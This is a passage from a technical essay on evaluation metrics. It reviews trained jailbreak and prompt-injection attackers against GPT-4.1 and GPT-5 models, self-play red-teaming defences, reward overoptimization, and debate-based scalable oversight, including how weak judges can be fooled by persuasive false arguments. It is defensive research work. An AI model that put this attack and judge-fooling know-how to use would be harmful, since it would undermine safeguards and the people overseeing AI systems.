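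Holeček and Lisý also flag any result where the trained attacker does worse than a copy of the frozen policy would. An attacker could always play that copy, so a best response must do at least as well, and falling short means the search failed. They flagged no results when they kept the strongest attacker. When they averaged the ten attackers, they flagged one result, R-NaD with NashDreamer in Goofspiel, where the attackers fell short on two of the ten training seeds. It was also the lowest value in the study, so part of that apparent safety came from failed attacks. An attacker that barely beats the copy passes this check, even if a much stronger attack exists.

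With five methods, two games, ten training seeds, three checkpoints, two roles and ten attackers for each combination, the protocol requires 6,000 attacker runs. These take 18 million gradient steps, compared with 3 million for training the 100 policies under attack. Even so, the ten attackers all used the same configuration and differed only in their seeds. Holeček and Lisý also ran MMD with generic settings from Rudolph and colleagues, and they acknowledge that tuning it for each game would probably improve its results. Their comparison of MMD with and without NashDreamer is fairer than their comparison of MMD and R-NaD, because both versions of MMD used the same settings.

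### How safe GPT-4.1 looks under different attackers

The choice of attacker can matter even more for language models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used several attackers to try to get harmful answers from GPT-4.1. The table gives their success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Each attacker could send either one message or up to five.

| Attacker | Messages | Attack success rate (%) |
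|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, prompted only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed | up to 5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed | up to 5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted only | up to 5 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to attack | 1 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to attack | up to 5 | 91.0 |

A lab that tested GPT-4.1 with only the untrained Qwen3.5-9B as the attacker would report that GPT-4.1 is almost perfectly safe. That attacker did badly largely because it often recognized the task as adversarial and held back. Removing a model's refusals wasn't enough to make it a good attacker, because it still had to learn which approaches worked.

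### Self-RedTeam

Researchers also train an attacker and a defender together to make models safer. As the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. A defender's success against the attacker it trained with is weak evidence of how it would perform in the worst case, so the important tests use attacks from outside that training.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers the rewritten request. A separate classifier judges the exchange. The attacker is rewarded if the answer is harmful or if the defender refuses a harmless request, and reinforcement learning updates the model on both roles.

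The Self-RedTeam paper proves that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, according to the judge. A defender can always score zero by refusing, so no attack can push an equilibrium defender below zero. But training doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, so the paper also tests the models on fixed benchmarks and against three attack methods that adapt to the model's answers. X-Teaming plans attacks over several messages, PAIR revises a single prompt after each failure, and AutoDAN searches for effective prompts automatically. The table gives attack success rates before and after Self-RedTeam training, in percent.

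| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88 → 62 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 → 80 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76 → 66 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

Every rate fell, but the highest rate in each row is the best available lower bound on the worst case. For the trained 7-billion-parameter model, that bound is 80%, from X-Teaming, whereas using PAIR alone would give 18.5%. All the X-Teaming rates are multiples of 2%, which would fit a test with 50 requests. If so, the fall from 88% to 80% is a difference of four requests and could be chance.

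The main ablation compares self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks, using the same model and batch settings and about the same training time. On the 14-billion-parameter model, self-play cut attack success on the WildJailbreak benchmark from 50.5% to 37.2%, but made almost no difference on DAN, another set of attack prompts (10.4% and 10.6%). The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly safe against them during training, but this was a weak test because the attacks didn't adapt to exploit new weaknesses.

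Liu and colleagues also compared Self-RedTeam with two outside defences, LLM-LAT and CircuitBreaker. LLM-LAT blocked almost every attack, but on Llama-3.1-8B the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. CircuitBreaker barely reduced successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B. The main text gives no tuning budget for either defence. Badly chosen settings would explain a model that refuses nearly everything at least as well as a bad method would, so this comparison is weak evidence against LLM-LAT.

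### Adaptive red teaming with GRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues train two separate models, an attacker and a defender. They first train the attacker alone against GPT-4.1. They then alternate between the two models, freezing one while GRPO updates the other, usually for ten steps at a time. GPT-4.1 scores the exchanges, and the defender also receives rewards for helpful answers to harmless requests.

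The best trained attacker succeeded on 82–93% of requests against models that had played no part in training. A comparison with SEMA, another trained attacker, used checkpoints released by SEMA's inventors. Against GPT-4.1, SEMA did slightly better on AdvBench (92.5% vs. 90.0%) and worse on HarmBench (84.5% vs. 91.0%). This comparison may favour the other attacker, which was trained against GPT-4.1.

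The main defender results come from fixed benchmarks, without a new attacker trained against the finished model. The figures for rival defences, including Self-RedTeam and a similar method called AdvGame, come from the AdvGame paper. Self-RedTeam's own paper reports different results for the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Model | Source of figures | DAN attacks that succeed (%) | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless XSTest requests answered (%) |
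|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Liu and colleagues | 39.0 | 86.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-RedTeam | Liu and colleagues | 22.2 | 48.9 | 96.0 |
| Starting model | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 39.3 | 85.9 | 95.6 |
| Self-RedTeam | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 36.6 | 41.1 | 82.8 |
| New method, 7B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 25.7 | 31.7 | 95.6 |
| New method, 14B attacker | Bullwinkel and colleagues | 24.0 | 21.2 | 93.6 |

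The two papers report similar results for the starting model, so their tests are probably similar. Their results for Self-RedTeam differ, perhaps because the AdvGame paper used an earlier version or different settings. The new method beats Self-RedTeam by at least 10 points on both DAN and harmless requests using the copied figures, but Self-RedTeam is slightly ahead on both using its own figures. The new method leads on WildJailbreak with either set. AdvGame resisted attacks better than the new method on DAN (10.3%) and WildJailbreak (8.5%), but it answered only 81.2% of the harmless requests.

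Bullwinkel and colleagues found that training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker gave lower attack success on all four benchmarks, and they conclude that a stronger attacker produces a more robust defender. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. In a separate experiment with three seeds, WildJailbreak scores had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so a 10-point gap between two single runs could be due to chance.

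### GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a much larger version of this approach at OpenAI. Its attacker specializes in prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content, such as a web page or file, that a model reads while working for someone else. OpenAI trained the attacker with about as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs.

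In each round, the attacker gets a goal and a place where it may insert text, such as one search result. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, which guards against empty wins like those in Go. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The attacker faces many defenders, all training at the same time, so that it doesn't learn the quirks of just one.

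The attacker's budget includes the number of queries it can make to the defender. In a test with an untrained attacker, success rose with the number of queries, and repeatedly revising one attack worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of queries the attacker could make.

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, with goals and environments it hadn't trained on. GPT-Red found more working attacks than the human competitors and more than GPT-5.5, which had the same tools. It also did better than GPT-5.5 at an equal number of queries. But GPT-5.5 was given only instructions and wasn't trained as an attacker. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of attacker training and doesn't show that GPT-Red's training method is better than another.

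OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red and says the model is its most robust to prompt injection so far. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in its evaluations. A defender may learn to resist the attacker it trained with but remain vulnerable to others, so a new attacker trained against the frozen GPT-5.6 would give a more informative bound on its exploitability.

### Why a failed search can't rule out a stronger attacker

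The same lower-bound reasoning applies to attacks on a model's weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues tested models by modifying their weights or internal activations. If a short fine-tuning run restores knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, that knowledge was still easy to recover. If the run fails, the reason may just be a bad learning rate.

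An exact best-response calculation covers every possible opponent, so it proves that none can win more than the one it finds. A trained attacker covers only the strategies its training reached, which can be few. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers settled on a few ways of framing their requests. One remedy increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and another left the main strategy unchanged. Attackers trained the same way with different seeds may all miss the same weakness, so agreement between them offers only limited reassurance.

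A stronger attacker can overturn earlier results. OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red in training each new production model since GPT-5.2, but GPT-Red still found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.5.

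## Win rates, reward scores and judge accuracy as substitutes

Trained attackers don't suit goals without an opponent, such as summarizing text or answering everyday questions. Researchers usually tune models for these goals by an average score, such as the win rate or the score from a reward model. When a weak judge supervises a stronger model, they usually measure how often the judge reaches the right answer. All three measures need less compute than a trained attacker, but a search for the best configuration can pick one that scores well because of errors in the measure.

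### Cycles among three models

A win rate estimates how often one judge prefers a model's responses to one opponent's on one set of prompts. Changing the judge, opponent or prompts can change the result. Suppose a test has equal numbers of coding, writing and maths prompts, and a judge ranks three models as follows.

| Prompts | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
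| Maths | C | A | B |

These are the same three rankings that made a group's preferences circular in the earlier example, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time. Here a single judge produces the cycle, even though its ranking is consistent on every prompt. If a lab uses B as its baseline, A wins 67% of comparisons and C wins only 33%. With A as the baseline, C wins 67% and B wins 33%.

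*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, among 20 models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model with one fixed baseline. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models formed a cycle on 4–8% of prompts, most often when the models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's formed one on 21–23% of prompts, which is barely more consistent than flipping a coin for each comparison, which would produce a cycle 25% of the time (2 of the 8 possible outcomes).

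Xu and colleagues found no cycles between whole models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair of responses in both orders. Smaller inconsistencies still affected the rankings, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank when each of the 20 models served as the baseline in turn. Models trained from the same starting point by different methods are often close in quality, so their ranking may be especially sensitive to the baseline.

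### What an Elo rating hides

Elo, a rating system from chess, gives each model i a single rating uᵢ and predicts that model i beats model j with probability σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), apart from a scaling constant. In the cycle above, all three models get the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, even though no pair is evenly matched.

Elo can also mislead when there is no cycle, as Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) showed in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks the models by their average win rates, which are 55% for A, 70% for B and 25% for C. B ranks first because it beats C so often, even though it loses to A more often than it wins. Adding more models like C would increase B's lead.

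A developer who tunes for Elo is therefore tuning for average performance on whatever prompts and opponents the test contains. If 60% of prompts are about coding and 20% about writing, an improvement in coding raises the average three times as much as an equal improvement in writing. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulated developers who kept adding models with higher Elo ratings. The models increasingly specialized in the skills most common in the prompts. Adding prompts chosen for how well they separated the models made this worse. Real developers also have other goals, so the simulation shows which way tuning for Elo pushes models but not how strongly.

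Publishing the win rate for every pair of methods avoids most of these problems, because readers can see cycles and lopsided results. Head-to-head results broadly agreed with exploitability in the games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, though they give only a lower bound on it.

### How a noisy judge changes a win rate

Spangher and colleagues estimated that the judge in their 200-prompt comparisons was right 70% of the time. Suppose people would prefer a method's responses on 60% of prompts, and the judge is equally likely to make a mistake whichever response is better. The judge will then prefer the method's responses with probability

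0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54.

With this judge, a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46/200), or about 3.5 points, so the result is 1.1 standard errors above an even split. This judge has about a 20% chance of detecting the difference with 200 prompts, compared with about 80% for a perfect judge. Raising its chance to 80% would take about 1,200 prompts.

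Symmetric errors can't fully explain these win rates, though. If the judge were wrong on 30% of prompts regardless of the responses, even a method that people always preferred would score only 70% on average. GRPO scored 75% on summaries, and several other methods scored 69%, which would correspond to a true win rate of 97.5%. The judge was probably right more often when one response was clearly better, so a single accuracy figure is only a rough guide.

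Judges can also favour one method. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula that covers this case:

p = wq₁ + (1 − w)(1 − q₀).

Here w is the true win rate of method A and p is the win rate the judge reports. q₁ is the probability that the judge picks A's response when it is better, and q₀ is the probability that it picks the other response when that one is better. Suppose A writes longer responses and the judge favors longer responses, so that q₁ is 0.8 and q₀ is 0.5. If people prefer A on 40% of prompts, the judge will pick it on 62%. Using more prompts would reduce the uncertainty in the judge's win rate but would not correct this bias.

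Tuning for this win rate would select configurations that write longer responses. Xu and colleagues report that the rank correlation between AlpacaEval results and human preferences rose from 81% to 95% after a correction for length.

If people label some of the comparisons, researchers can estimate q₁ and q₀ and solve the formula for w:

w = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting for judge errors in this way, with confidence intervals that cover uncertainty in both the test and the human labels. The correction also increases the standard error. In the symmetric example the denominator is 0.4, so correcting 54% to 60% raises the standard error from 3.5 points to 8.8, even if the error rates are known exactly.

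*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applied this correction to win rates with human labels for 10% of the data, and the average confidence interval was 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference instead takes the human win rate on the labelled prompts and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's win rates on the unlabelled and labelled prompts. Its intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, still far too wide to separate two similar training methods.

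Using the same judge error rates for every model reduces the number of labels needed but can reverse a comparison. Fiedler measured judge quality as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For one judge marking answers to biology questions as right or wrong, quality was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a correction that assumed equal error rates across models ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

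A win rate is enough when the goal is to beat particular opponents on ordinary prompts and the lead is much larger than any plausible bias in the judge. For a lead of a few points, researchers need human labels for each method's responses.

### Why a longer search can make the true result worse

A learned reward score estimates how much people would like a response. Reinforcement learning already pushes a language model toward responses that the reward model overrates. Picking the configuration with the highest reward then selects for the same errors again.

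Suppose 98% of configurations produce models with a reward of about 7 and a true quality of 7. The other 2% produce models with a habit, such as sounding certain about everything, that raises the reward to 9 but lowers true quality to 4. A search of 10 random configurations includes at least one of these with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, while a search of 100 includes one 87% of the time. If the model with the highest reward is selected, its average true quality is about 6.5 after 10 tries and 4.4 after 100. A method with a larger tuning budget can therefore get a higher reward but a worse model.

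Fresh seeds and new prompts don't solve this problem, because a reward model that overrates confident answers will probably do so on new prompts too. Researchers need a score with different errors, such as human ratings or a second reward model trained on separate comparisons. They should use this second score only for the final test, because repeatedly choosing configurations by it would favor those that benefit from its errors.

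### Reward overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing a language model's responses for a reward model's score affects their true quality. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimized responses for a smaller model's score and checked the gold score.

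They tracked how far the responses had moved from those of the starting model using the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a trained model π and a starting model π₀, this is the average of

log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]

over responses y sampled from π. It is zero if the two models behave identically. If training makes each response that π gives ten times as likely as it was before, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

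Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

PPO: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases, the gold reward rises and then falls. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

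Random errors alone wouldn't explain the fall. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of true quality, a fixed share of any increase in measured reward would be real, as in the earlier formula for selection bias, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the measured one but never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have some other structure. For example, the reward model may be less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on.

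### Comparing methods at equal KL divergence

If one method moves a model much further from its starting point than another does, its higher reward may only mean that it optimized harder. Researchers can correct for this by comparing methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Ideally, they plot each method's held-out reward or human score against KL divergence, like a trade-off frontier in unlearning.

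The choice of reward can change the result of a comparison. Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the learned reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward, so a comparison that used the learned reward would have shown a gain that wasn't real. They mostly used default PPO settings and warn that this result could be especially sensitive to hyperparameters.

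Equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimization either. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point on the reward curve, both while the reward was rising and while it was falling. Some changes to a model, such as a new writing style, can increase the divergence without affecting the reward. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. An equal-KL comparison shows which method gains more for a given change in behaviour. To compare the best results each method can reach, researchers should use the peaks of the reward curves, with the stopping points chosen on separate data.

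### What later work found

Methods without a reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. The formula for PPO also fitted these results. Correcting the training objective for response length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

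How far a model can safely move depends on the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analysed a simplified problem in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution. They proved that, with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once the KL divergence K exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, increasing it further can't help, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses. Ten times as many comparisons raise this limit by only about 2.3.

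To test the formula, they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. This is strong evidence that returns to more data diminish quickly, but the exact formula is less certain.

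Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses. They didn't train language models on the rewards. PPO uses KL divergence differently, so their numbers may not apply directly to training.

A learned reward is most useful for a modest search close to the starting model, especially with a lot of preference data. Longer searches need an independent check. Spangher and colleagues found that some methods earned high rewards while repeating identical outputs.

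### Judge accuracy depends on the baseline

Future models may give answers that their human supervisors can't check directly. One proposed solution is debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Researchers often score such procedures by judge accuracy, the share of questions the judge gets right.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone on nine sets of questions. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Debate did better than the judge alone mainly when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. Its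 advantage over the judge alone was small or absent on most other sets.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that both baselines are weak. A judge who hears both sides has an obvious advantage over one who, half the time, hears only the wrong side, and a judge working alone may have less information. Judge accuracy also rewards trusting a model that happens to be honest. If the model picks the right answer 90% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says is 90% accurate without supervising it.

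They propose the agent score difference, which measures how much a model gains by arguing for the truth:

ASD = log p_true − log p_false.

Here p_true is the judge's probability for the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_false is the judge's probability for the false answer after the model has argued for that instead. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they needn't add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference in log probability is log(0.8/0.6), or 0.29. A model rewarded for convincing the judge then has a slight incentive to argue for the true answer.

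The table applies both measures to some invented cases. Accuracy here is the average probability that the judge gives the true answer.

| Procedure | p_true | p_false | Judge accuracy (%) | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.65 | 0.35 | 65 | 0.62 |
| Consultancy, wrong answer half the time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.29 |
| Consultancy, model picks and is right 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0.6 | 76 | 0.29 |
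| Debate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 70 | 0.85 |
| Judge believes a model that is right 90% of the time | 1 | 1 | 90 | 0 |

Debate has higher judge accuracy than one version of consultancy and lower accuracy than the other, although the judge is equally easy to fool in both versions. Blind trust has the highest accuracy, so a developer who tuned the procedure for judge accuracy could make the judge more trusting. Under the agent score difference, blind trust scores zero.

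Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To avoid infinite logarithms, they used a version that equals 2(p_true − p_false). Debate scored 1.37 to 1.42, the judge alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored 0.28 to 0.37. Debate beat consultancy by a large margin, but it beat the judge alone by 7 to 9 points of probability on a small set of questions.

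### Untrained debaters

The agent score difference is reliable only if the model defending the false answer argues well. A model that argues poorly lowers p_false and makes any procedure look safer, just as a badly trained attacker does. In both studies, researchers told ordinary models which answer to defend but didn't train them to persuade the judge.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only after debaters have finished training on the judge's decisions. Their tests used debaters without this training as a stand-in. They also note that developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending false answers.

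Two results from Kenton and colleagues are weak evidence about training. More persuasive debaters led to slightly higher judge accuracy, which is encouraging. But letting debaters choose the most persuasive of four drafts, a crude imitation of training, made no clear difference to accuracy. Earlier work they cite reported promising results from trained debaters, but on a single reading-comprehension dataset.

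Judge accuracy is enough to show that a procedure helps a particular judge use a particular model today. To support claims about training, researchers need to train debaters for each procedure with comparable tuning budgets, including debaters rewarded for winning with false answers.

### One metric for tuning and another for the final test

The table suggests a selection metric and a separate final metric for each kind of training goal.

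| Training goal | Selection metric | Final metric |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Loss on validation text | Loss on unused text, plus benchmark scores |
| Learning a task with checkable answers | Accuracy on validation problems | Accuracy on new problems, averaged over several samples |
| Pleasing users | Learned reward, or win rate against several opponents | Human preferences, or a held-out reward model, plotted against KL divergence |
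| Staying safe during fine-tuning | Attack success rate among configurations that reach a minimum task score | Success rate of newly trained attackers, plus refusals of harmless requests |
| Unlearning | Forgetting and utility on validation data | The trade-off frontier on new questions, plus attempts to recover the knowledge |
| Playing a small zero-sum game | Exact exploitability | Exact exploitability of newly trained policies |
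| Playing a large zero-sum game | Gain of a briefly trained opponent | Gain of the strongest of several new, well-tuned opponents |
| Supervising a stronger model | Agent score difference on validation questions | Agent score difference and judge accuracy with newly trained debaters, against stated baselines |
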